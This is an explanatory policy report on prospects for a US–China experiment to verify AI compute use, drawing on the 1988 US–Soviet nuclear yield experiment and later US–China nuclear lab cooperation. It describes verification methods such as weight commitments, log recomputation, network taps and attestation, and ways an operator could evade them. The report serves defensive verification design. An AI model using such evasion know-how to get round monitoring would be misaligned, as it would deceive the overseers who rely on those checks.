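# Prospects for a joint US–China technical experiment on AI verification

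## What a joint verification experiment is

A joint verification experiment is a trial in which two states apply agreed measuring methods to an agreed event or facility, to learn whether the methods work and whether both sides can tolerate them. It is not used to determine whether anyone has broken a rule. The name dates from 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union measured the force of each other's underground nuclear explosions. Researchers on AI policy, including Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025), now cite that case as a precedent for technical cooperation between rivals. A comparable trial between the United States and China would involve the computers that train and run AI models. A small trial is technically within reach, though the methods are not yet ready for policing a treaty. Whether it happens depends less on the technology than on whether the two governments, which compete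 over AI hardware, will let each other's specialists near the machines.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, describes verification mechanisms that vary in maturity and still need research and testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access, verification and security could unsettle the official AI talks that the two presidents agreed on in May 2026.

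### The parts of an experiment

The two sides first choose an event to measure. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union chose one explosion at each country's test site. For AI, the event would be a workload (a job run on AI chips), such as a week of training a small model on machines that both sides have inspected. The two sides then agree on a claim, a statement precise enough for a check to confirm or refute, such as "this explosion had a force of so many kilotons" or "these chips ran only the declared model". The statement "our AI is safe" is too vague to check.

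Each side also brings instruments, or at least methods. In its statement on the first 1988 test (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House promised measurements using techniques each side had proposed, scientists from both countries at both sites, and a joint discussion of the results. The discussion matters as much as the instruments because, if each side kept its readings to itself, neither could find out whether the other's method gave the right answer.

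In a joint verification experiment, the two sides test verification methods without judging each other's compliance. A UN expert panel quoted by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines verification as gathering and analyzing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. The 1988 experiment had a narrower purpose. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes it as a chance for nuclear experts to compare the accuracy of their measuring methods. In their joint statement of June 1988, also in the Reagan Library (1988), the two leaders told negotiators to finish the treaty's verification rules after the experiment. A method's failure in such a trial is still a useful result, because nobody is relying on the method yet.

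The definition also applies outside nuclear arms control. In September 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a "bilateral verification experiment and data exchange" for chemical weapons, which FAS's *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996) summarizes. They exchanged figures on their stocks and visited facilities that the host had picked. Later each side could make five inspections, including one trial "challenge" inspection. The experiment was meant to make it easier to reach a global ban, which came into force only in 1997. It was less purely an experiment than the 1988 case, because the inspectors were also checking whether the declared figures were true.

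An exercise that lacks one of these parts may still be worth doing, but it can show less. In February 1989, West Germany held a trial inspection at a German chemical plant to see whether the draft chemical weapons ban gave inspectors workable criteria, and it reported on the trial to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. No foreign rival took part, so the trial could show little about what a rival would accept. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* lists a mock inspection in March 2023, in which a team practiced confirming the absence of nuclear weapons at a former Swiss air-defense site. No nuclear-armed state had to open one of its own sites. In "demonstrative verification", the subject of UNIDIR's *Verification Without a Treaty*, a single state sets out to prove that it is keeping a promise.

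### Inspections, satellites, safety tests and hotlines

Treaty inspections take place under rules already in force, and their findings can become evidence of a breach. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side gave the other data about its forces and then admitted inspectors to check it. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the last such treaty between the two countries has expired without a replacement.

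A country can spy on another by satellite without its permission. The United States and the Soviet Union checked SALT I, their 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers, entirely by "national technical means", meaning satellites and other intelligence. That worked because missile silos are visible from above. Data centers are visible too, but satellite pictures show little about what the chips inside are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of possible methods, therefore treats such pictures as only a supplement.

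Joint safety testing examines how a model behaves. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests, for example, that the two countries share their approaches to testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Such tests can show how the given model behaves, but not whether a company later runs that model or a different one. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfect set of tests would not help against a hidden model that nobody knew to test.

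A hotline carries messages but does not measure anything. One example is the link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Moscow and Washington, which opened in the 1980s. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes an AI counterpart with consultations after an incident.

### What AI verification checks, and why in data centers

AI verification means giving one party good grounds to believe a statement about what another party has done with its AI systems. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief on the most capable general-purpose models, gives examples of what could be checked, such as how much computing a training run used, where the chips are, and whether a developer carried out the safety tests it promised. The check should not reveal the developer's secrets or a way to attack the system. The board does not expect verifiers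 to determine a model's intentions, because it judges that techniques for understanding the inner workings of models are too weak to prove anything reliably to an outsider.

So the field has turned to compute, meaning the chips used for AI or the number of arithmetic operations they perform. Training a leading model requires a great deal of it, and by the board's figures the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Chips on this scale fill large buildings that use a lot of power. Inspectors can count the chips, which can't be copied the way data or software can. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. These same qualities also allow governments to withhold chips, which makes them a matter of dispute.

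How much a verifier could establish this way is less certain. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could check compliance with rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, but see severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Baker and colleagues consider only jobs that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months, so smaller jobs may go undetected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more pessimistic assessment of whether anyone can prove that a data center is not being used for a large training run. Training spread over many sites and more efficient algorithms are likely to make several of the checks easier to evade.

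A joint experiment would address only part of this problem. Baker and colleagues separate checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing, which might take place on spare capacity in a known data center or in an unreported building. A trial at an agreed site can test whether the declared work is genuine and whether the chips had time left for other work. It cannot show that a country has no secret data center, so states would have to rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers for that.

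The chips in a data center do two sorts of work. In training, they pass large amounts of data through a model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, a little at a time. When they run a finished model, which engineers call inference, the weights stay as they are: a question goes in and an answer comes out. An agreement to slow AI development might limit training while allowing companies to go on serving their customers, and since the same chips can do both jobs, counting them would not settle which one they were doing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* accordingly gives three sample claims:

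- this compute is doing only inference;
- the model in use is the one that passed certain tests;
- training is following agreed code and data.

Amodo builds verification hardware and has an interest in the demand for it. But *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, also includes distinguishing inference from training among the goals of its proposed system.

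### A small example

The prover makes a claim, and the verifier tests it. Baker and colleagues take these terms from computer security. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. In a joint experiment, the two countries would presumably take turns in each role.

Suppose an operator claims that its hall of 1,000 chips did nothing from Monday to Friday but answer questions with model M. On Monday morning, the operator puts the file of M's weights through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the verifier. This string, called a commitment, reveals practically nothing about the weights, but if the operator later changes even one of them, the file will no longer produce the same string. Each evening, the operator commits in the same way to that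 day's log of questions and answers.

On Saturday the verifier picks log entries at random. The operator loads those entries and the weights onto a computer that both sides trust, checks them against the commitments in the verifier's presence, and runs the questions again to see whether M gives the recorded answers, a step called recomputation. Because the entries are chosen at random, only a few need checking. If 5 percent of the entries are false and a check always exposes a false one, 60 checks will catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, however long the log is. For the same reason, MIRI's design relies on random sampling from records committed in advance.

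A commitment shows that the log has not changed since the operator handed over the string, but not that the log was complete, so an operator could leave out a second model it had trained. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to make such omissions harder to hide with a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing along a data center's cables. The verifier hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves the building, and the prover must later show that the declared work accounts for the traffic. Both sides must also believe that the shared computer will not leak the weights, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

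In an attestation, the chip produces a signed statement about the software it is running or the state it is in, and the verifier checks the signature. The UN board describes power meters that could similarly attest to their own readings and to the absence of tampering. Attestation avoids re-running the computation, but the verifier has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach.

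Most such checks reveal information beyond the claim being checked. The log in the example would also show what customers had asked. This extra information is called collateral information, and it can make even an accurate method unwelcome. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the site of a Tsinghua University research center, Dong invites scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to develop independent checks "without exposing model weights or trade secrets". A joint experiment would have to record both how often a method catches a false claim and how much collateral information it reveals.

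### Who would run it

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. In Track I talks, officials speak for their governments, as they did at the US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses. Track 1.5 talks include both private experts and officials, with the officials attending unofficially. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives the example of a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019. Track II talks include only private experts. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of Track II talks that officials later took over. Track 1.5 and Track II talks cannot bind a government, and the United States Institute of Peace considers them most successful when they have some connection to official policymaking.

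The choice of track matters more for an experiment than for a conversation. Only governments could carry out the 1988 nuclear experiment, because private groups do not own nuclear test sites. Private groups do own AI chips, however, and Amodo is already building a pilot recomputation system on a single rack of Nvidia processors. American and Chinese researchers could therefore try out methods on a small scale under Track II, the channel that the Carnegie Endowment recommends for less sensitive exchanges on AI safety. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls for more scientists in both unofficial tracks, with a role for the US national laboratories. Strictly speaking, a trial between private groups would be a rehearsal for a joint verification experiment, since neither state would have tested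 what it can tolerate. Private researchers would also be subject to export controls, the rules that require a government license to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals.

The prospects for a US–China trial therefore depend on three questions. Can the methods measure anything useful on real chips when the prover is trying to cheat? Would both sides accept them, when access that reassures the verifier often alarms the host? And would law and politics allow the trial, given that its instruments might need licenses and the two countries are competing over the hardware it would study?

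## The 1988 US–Soviet experiment and its lessons

The 1988 experiment grew out of a dispute about whether one country could measure another's nuclear explosions from a distance. On 3 July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Verification had little influence on the choice of limit, according to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993). The US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his defense secretary then insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored compliance with any of these limits.

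Both governments said they kept to the treaty's 150-kiloton limit from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. President Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban on testing. President Reagan's administration opposed a complete ban, argued that seismic readings were too inaccurate to verify even the 150-kiloton limit, and accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

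### One magnitude, two yields

Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion, meaning its force, in two steps. They first work out a magnitude from the P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and usually reach a station first:

m = log₁₀(A/T) + C

A is the height of the largest wave in the first few seconds, T is the time that wave takes to complete one cycle, and C corrects for distance. Seismologists average m over many stations and convert the average to a yield with a formula fitted to earlier explosions of known yield.

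American analysts took their formula mainly from tests in Nevada, where the rock deep underground is hot, perhaps even partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and it transmits the wave strongly. The same bomb therefore makes a larger signal in Kazakhstan, as the congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains. The size of the effect is clear from two formulas that Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998) set side by side in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, with Y as the yield in kilotons:

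- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

If the Soviet Union tested a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons, the most the treaty allowed, the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ 150 = 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or a yield of about 465 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to have about three times the permitted yield.

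The remedy is to subtract a correction from the magnitude before using the Nevada formula. In this example, a correction of 0.4 gives a yield of about 150 kilotons, while 0.2 gives about 260. The US government's correction was too small. Its scientific advisers accepted in 1977 that a correction was needed, but they recommended only about half the value that the data suggested, to avoid ever underestimating a Soviet test. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) puts the official correction at 0.2 and the right one for Semipalatinsk at about 0.45. People who alleged Soviet cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons for the largest tests, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. American officials had evidence of the problem as early as 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

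Neither the Office of Technology Assessment's analysis nor Evernden and Marsh's supports the claims that the Soviet Union tested at two or three times the 150-kiloton limit. By some methods, about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the limit, but when the Office assessed American tests the same way, about as many of those did too. Some estimates will inevitably be above the limit when a country tests right up to it and measurements scatter around the true value. Evernden and Marsh's results were slightly less reassuring, because even with their larger correction, five big Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons. That could reflect small errors in the formula or tests slightly over the limit. The treaty's accompanying understandings tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

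The scatter in the seismic estimates became a subject of dispute. Officials described the seismic method as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and an equal chance of being measured above 600, so a government planning to cheat couldn't know which result it would get.

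Seismologists could also reduce random error by combining different kinds of wave. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√n, so two methods with a factor of 2 give 1.6 and three give 1.5. Averaging does not reduce an error that shifts every reading in the same direction, as the difference in geology did. To correct that error, the Americans needed to calibrate their estimates with a seismic recording of a Soviet explosion whose yield they knew independently. The 1974 treaty provided for the two countries to exchange such yields, but only after they had ratified it. Many experts doubted the value of these figures because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the other's.

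### The private seismic project of 1986

The obvious way to get better data was to put instruments inside the Soviet Union. In 1979 American negotiators proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet side accepted a few months later. By then Soviet forces had intervened in Afghanistan, and the US government decided its new controls on technology transfer barred it from supplying the seismograph.

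Private scientists got further. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same, but it declined. The following month the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences with direct access to Gorbachev, suggested to an American colleague, Frank von Hippel, that the Soviet Union might let outsiders monitor its test site. Von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989) describes what followed. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had a similar plan, but the Soviet foreign ministry found it unacceptable, so he approached the Academy instead. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, the scientists considered three proposals and chose Cochran's, the only one that did not depend on the US government. Less than two months later, American seismologists were recording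 100 kilometers from the Soviet test site.

Von Hippel judged that the project had more political effect than Gorbachev's moratorium, because it showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitoring equipment on its soil. The Pentagon office responsible for arms control policy opposed the project. An official there explained that the office had made verification its main public objection to a complete test ban, and that the private scientists were trying to undermine that objection.

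Three joint US–Soviet experiments followed in Kazakhstan in September 1987, according to Khalturin and colleagues, using charges of 9 to 20 tons of chemical explosive. In April 1988 an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey began a joint program with the Soviet Academy, with plans for about 20 permanent stations. None of this work led directly to the official experiment, for which the Reagan administration had a different method in mind. But by the time the two governments began planning it, American instruments had already been operating near the Soviet test site.

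### The American cable

The administration's preferred method was CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. Workers drill a second hole about ten meters from the bomb hole and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and equipment at the surface records how quickly the intact part shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave over a few thousandths of a second. A bigger bomb drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can calculate the yield if they know the properties of the rock.

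Based on four trials in Nevada, the administration predicted in 1986 that CORRTEX would measure the yields of Soviet tests above 50 kilotons to within a factor of 1.3 if the rock was of a kind familiar from American testing. Later work broadly supported this figure. *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithm* (Pound and Kent, 1990) applied the method to forty explosions and found an uncertainty of about 26 percent above 40 kilotons.

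CORRTEX also infers the yield indirectly, from the movement of rock, although officials called it a "direct" measurement. For a test near the treaty limit, an error of one meter in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Analysts must also choose which fraction of a second of data to use. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, one interval gave an average of 110 kilotons and a slightly narrower one gave 60, and analysts knew which to prefer only from experience with similar rock.

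The Soviet government favored seismic monitoring, which did not need foreigners at every test. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic monitoring could also estimate yields to within a factor of 1.3 once someone had calibrated the Soviet site, and suggested using CORRTEX once or twice to do so. CORRTEX can't detect a secret test, because engineers must drill a hole for it beforehand. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this limitation as a virtue, since work on CORRTEX took time away from work on monitoring a complete ban.

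### The two explosions

Specialists from US and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats with the verification rules. At the Washington summit that December, the two governments agreed to a joint experiment. Soviet specialists visited the Nevada Test Site in January 1988, and on 30 May the American and Soviet foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the formal agreement in Moscow. Each team brought its own equipment, and the US Air Force flew the American instruments to Kazakhstan in a C-5B transport plane, which landed near the Soviet test site.

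Several dozen Soviet scientists attended the Nevada test, code-named Kearsarge, on 17 August 1988. In a statement that day, held by the Reagan Library, the White House said it hoped the experiment would give Moscow the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX.

The Americans had put cables in both the bomb's hole and the second one. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, the readings were about 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations far from Nevada had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield, using the method that American officials had dismissed as unreliable. Its headline was about CORRTEX registering an American "violation". The chief US negotiator said that the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it.

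If 140 kilotons was right, the higher CORRTEX reading was too large by a factor of 163/140, or 1.16. That was well within the promised factor of 1.3, yet the reading falsely indicated a violation. Seismologists had argued for years that normal measurement error could make compliant Soviet tests look like violations, and American officials now had to make the same argument about a US test.

The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from two kinds of seismic wave, using conversion curves seismologists had drawn up before the test. The US government refused to release the official yield. According to a sworn statement by Cochran, a Soviet deputy foreign minister said that Moscow had itself suggested publication. A lawsuit to obtain the figures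 ended without success when the Soviet Union dissolved. The two governments could compare their results in private, but outside scientists could not fully check the comparison.

Less is public about how each side protected its secrets. An inventory of the experiment's records at the National Archives lists a preliminary evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device", a memo on "intrusiveness issues", a security briefing for both sides and a transfer of data on five diskettes. The device was presumably meant to stop cables near the bomb from picking up anything besides the shock wave. The inventory at least shows that both the instruments and the transfer of data needed their own rules.

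Several participants cared less about the readings than about the people they met. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies quotes some of them, including Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and considered personal contact with American nuclear physicists the main result.

### How much the experiment changed

Negotiators completed a new verification protocol that allowed on-site measurement. On 25 September 1990, the Senate unanimously approved the treaty and its 1976 companion on peaceful nuclear explosions. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits the experiment with making both the protocol and ratification possible.

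van der Vink and Paine tell a less flattering story. They argue that the quarrel over measurement mostly concealed a disagreement inside the US government about whether to restrict testing at all. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered seismic monitoring adequate even with an uncertainty factor of two, on the grounds that repeated cheating would show up and a single oversized test would bring little advantage. The Reagan administration looked at better methods and found them inadequate. In 1987, when members of Congress proposed 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, the White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

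The Soviets had their own reasons for going along. A foreign ministry official told Paine that after the moratorium failed to win over Washington, Soviet policy on test limits was essentially to avoid offending the administration, in order to get agreements on strategic weapons and on forces in Europe. The authors also suspect that Soviet weapons scientists welcomed CORRTEX as a way to relieve domestic pressure for a complete ban.

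Both accounts can be largely right. The experiment removed the administration's stated objection to ratifying and let it ratify on terms it had chosen. The readings alone would probably not have been enough, since earlier seismic evidence had changed so little. They may have softened the accusations of cheating. In February 1990 the Bush administration no longer called Soviet violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

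By then the limit mattered less, because both countries had tested their larger warheads before 1976 and more accurate missiles had reduced the need for very powerful warheads. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, a month after the Senate vote, so the United States never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

*Back to the Future* (Mayhew, 2021) describes the experiment as the start of decades of cooperation between American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear laboratories. That cooperation had almost disappeared by the time Russia suspended a scientific agreement in 2016. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories also had exchanges.

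### Which conditions of 1988 hold for AI

In 1988 both teams measured a single physical quantity, so if their results differed, everyone could see by how much and look for the reason. An AI trial can come close to this if it tests a narrow claim, such as the number of operations in a training run, but a claim about which model is running does not involve a quantity. Even so, the number of operations is an imperfect guide to what governments worry about. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that more efficient algorithms can produce the same capability with less computing, and that a finished model can gain new abilities by using more computing while it answers.

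Calibration would be easier for AI than it was for nuclear testing, where it took years of diplomacy and two nuclear explosions. Even the most accurate way to measure a bomb's yield, chemical analysis of the radioactive debris, is uncertain by about 10 percent. The organizers of an AI trial could run a small computing job whose exact size both sides knew in advance, and repeat it as often as they liked.

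Cheating is harder to deal with in AI verification than in nuclear test monitoring. A shock wave obeys the same physics whoever sets off the bomb, whereas the logs and signatures in a data center come from machines that the host controls. The Office of Technology Assessment distinguished random errors, which a cheater can't use because no one can predict them, from systematic errors, which one side can exploit if the other doesn't know about them. A flaw in AI monitoring software would usually be systematic, because a trick that works once will probably work again. An AI trial would therefore need a team that deliberately tried to deceive the instruments, which does not appear in the published accounts of the 1988 experiment.

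Rough parity also made the nuclear experiment easier. Between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278, and neither expected a few extra kilotons to change the balance between them. Daley doubts that AI offers a comparable basis for restraint. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival of what it is doing, though the rival may be eager for such an arrangement. This is a stronger objection to a treaty than to a trial, since a trial would not limit either country's AI development. A trial could still favor one side if the visitors learned more from the host's machines than the host learned from theirs.

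The government-owned test sites of 1988 were remote and had few other uses. Daley notes that a company's cluster of AI chips may serve paying customers, research, intelligence agencies and the military. Monitoring it could reveal how fast a country can mobilize computing power and where its bottlenecks are. In 1988 the cable could measure a bomb's force without anyone having to hand over its design. Daley doubts that anyone yet knows how to separate the needed measurements from secret information so cleanly in AI. He asks for "filterability", meaning that the inspected party can check what a monitoring system has collected, kept and passed on.

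Nuclear measurements sometimes revealed more than inspectors needed to know. In July 1989 a private American team, again including Cochran, held a radiation detector over a warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea to show that inspectors could detect nuclear weapons on ships. The team detected the warhead easily, but about 20 minutes of readings also revealed that its uranium was all highly enriched, that almost no heavy metal shielded it, and that some of the uranium had probably been through a Soviet production reactor. The Soviet government had agreed to the measurement, and von Hippel and a co-author published the details that November. An AI company that lets visitors record its network traffic or power use could likewise reveal more than it intends. Using a separate test installation, one of several possible trial designs, would reduce that risk.

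Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted the experiment, but for different reasons. Reagan wanted CORRTEX accepted and the old treaty ratified, while Gorbachev wanted a complete test ban and was willing to go along with Washington to get there. So two leaders don't need to share a goal, but each needs some use for the result. This condition is only partly met for AI. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to hold official talks, whereas the American and Soviet governments agreed on the experiment itself at the Washington summit of 1987.

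Of the conditions present in 1988, a treaty is the one most clearly missing for AI. The teams then knew that the relevant limit was 150 kilotons and that their results were needed for a protocol. No US–China agreement sets any limit on AI, which raises the question of what a joint experiment would be for.

The Group of Scientific Experts, a body of seismologists attached to the disarmament talks in Geneva, spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a complete nuclear test ban that did not yet exist. Negotiators later built its ideas into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The private project of 1986 also ran without any treaty on a complete ban. Daley accepts the Group as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but calls it an imperfect model because it took twenty years and could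 rely on existing arms control institutions. AI hardware and training methods would change many times in such a period. He proposes short rounds of testing that the participants can revise, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or with the two countries working in parallel.

Technical work without a political agreement can also go wrong. In the summer of 1958, American, British and Soviet scientists meeting in Geneva agreed on a network of stations to monitor a test ban. When diplomats took over that autumn, the American delegation presented new data suggesting that the network might have to be larger. The Soviet side found it hard to believe that anyone would change position for purely scientific reasons, and much of the early optimism about the talks faded. The American data may well have been sound, but Soviet scientists had not helped to collect it. In a joint experiment, both sides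 would at least see an unwelcome result at the same time.

If testing waits for a treaty, the verification technology may be ready too late. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a plan to place surplus material from nuclear weapons under international inspection without revealing weapon secrets. Mayhew notes that the scientists carried on after the plan lapsed, but demonstrated a prototype acceptable to both countries' security officials only in 2010, long after their governments had lost interest.

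## Earlier technical cooperation between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists worked together from 1994 to 1999, although their countries were not allies and had no arms control treaty with each other. Their program was much smaller than the US–Soviet experiment of 1988 and is less well known. It ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) by Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, helped to found the program, and defends it.

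### From visits to a program

The contacts began with basic physics. In July 1978 Los Alamos received a Chinese delegation that included Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist from Fudan University in Shanghai. Yang knew a Los Alamos scientist from their time as young researchers in Copenhagen. He also had close ties to China's bomb program, which few people knew about even in China.

In the early 1980s Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock, which his former colleagues wanted because the ground affects seismic signals. His hosts asked for help with electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but the US Department of Energy, which oversees the weapons laboratories, refused. Another American group visited Lop Nur in 1990, and three of its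 five members had links to intelligence work.

Scientists also began discussing arms control. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist, was advising China on a particle collider in Beijing and used the connection to propose regular discussions. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) describes a meeting in May 1988 at which Panofsky met about 30 Chinese scientists, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Zhu Guangya, a leader of the weapons program, had obtained permission for the talks from the Central Military Commission but did not attend the formal sessions. During a second round that October, he received nightly reports and suggested questions for his colleagues to ask. Three years later, Zhu set up a standing Chinese group for these discussions.

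In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Department of Energy to establish scientific exchanges with China's weapons laboratories. The American laboratories Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia took part. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research center, also joined. Hecker had wanted to start with basic science and move on to the safety of nuclear weapons, but the State Department limited the work to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material.

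Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's China programs, sets out the agreed objectives in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The laboratories would develop technology for arms control, look for ways to share information about nuclear sites without exposing secrets, and build lasting professional relationships. The United States was paying for much of its parallel program with Russia, but it sent no money to China. Each side contributed its own equipment and staff.

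### The Beijing demonstration

The largest joint project was a demonstration of nuclear material protection, control and accounting, held in the summer of 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, just outside Beijing. Protection prevents theft, control determines who may have access to the material or move it, and accounting checks the records against the material in storage.

The two teams equipped a vault-like room that held real nuclear material. China supplied the room, the material and the measuring equipment, including counters that detect neutrons arriving almost together. Atoms release such bursts when they split, so the counts indicate how much plutonium or uranium a container holds without anyone opening it. The Americans supplied intrusion sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and software for measurement and bookkeeping. Before the event, scientists from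 Los Alamos, Sandia and the Chinese weapons academy had worked together on the specifications.

The demonstration lasted a week and was intended for officials from the Chinese government and nuclear industry. It showed that the two sides could agree on equipment and make it work together in one room. China was learning to guard its own material, which suited both governments and revealed little. Neither country was checking a claim by the other, so the demonstration was not a joint verification experiment.

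The program's other work was also fairly safe. In 1997 American and Chinese scientists began a two-year comparison of atmospheric models, which trace airborne radioactivity back to its source and can help to expose a secret nuclear test. They used sample problems and data from the Chinese weather service. That August, 18 Chinese weapons scientists attended a workshop in Beijing on nuclear export controls, in the same week that China issued new rules on the subject. Contacts with such specialists could influence policy. *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (Hsu 1999) describes the specialists in China's nuclear establishment as the only Chinese experts who understood both the strategy and the technology of arms control well. Some of them had helped to negotiate the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996.

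### What each side kept back

A committee from six American agencies and White House offices oversaw the program, and no government officials took part in the exchanges. In 1994 Chinese scientists asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused.

Yang told Hecker that he could deal directly with China's weapons academy if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the military commission above it if he came as an official. There was to be "no mixing". This arrangement made the academy surprisingly accessible, though its openness had limits. China carried out a nuclear test in October 1994, during the week Hecker's team spent at the academy's headquarters in Mianyang, and Hecker learned of it only later.

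China also turned down the American proposal that came closest to real verification. In 1996 the Americans suggested a joint seismic experiment, in which scientists from both countries would analyze recordings of mining activity so that nobody would later mistake such activity for a nuclear test. The weapons academy replied that this was not its field. The institute that had conducted China's nuclear tests feared that the data would help outsiders work out the yields of past explosions. The fear was reasonable, since American seismologists had needed this kind of local data to correct their estimates of Soviet test yields.

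The Americans then proposed an exercise that needed no real data. *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises* (Filarowski, 1998) presented the plan for a seminar in Shanghai in the autumn of 1998. A control team would invent a scenario, with or without a secret nuclear test, set in an area of 1,000 square kilometers. The team would prepare ambiguous evidence, because a country that cheated would hide its test among other activities. Over several days, inspectors would decide where to look and what equipment to use. The control team would then assess their performance, including how well they had negotiated with the people playing the inspected country.

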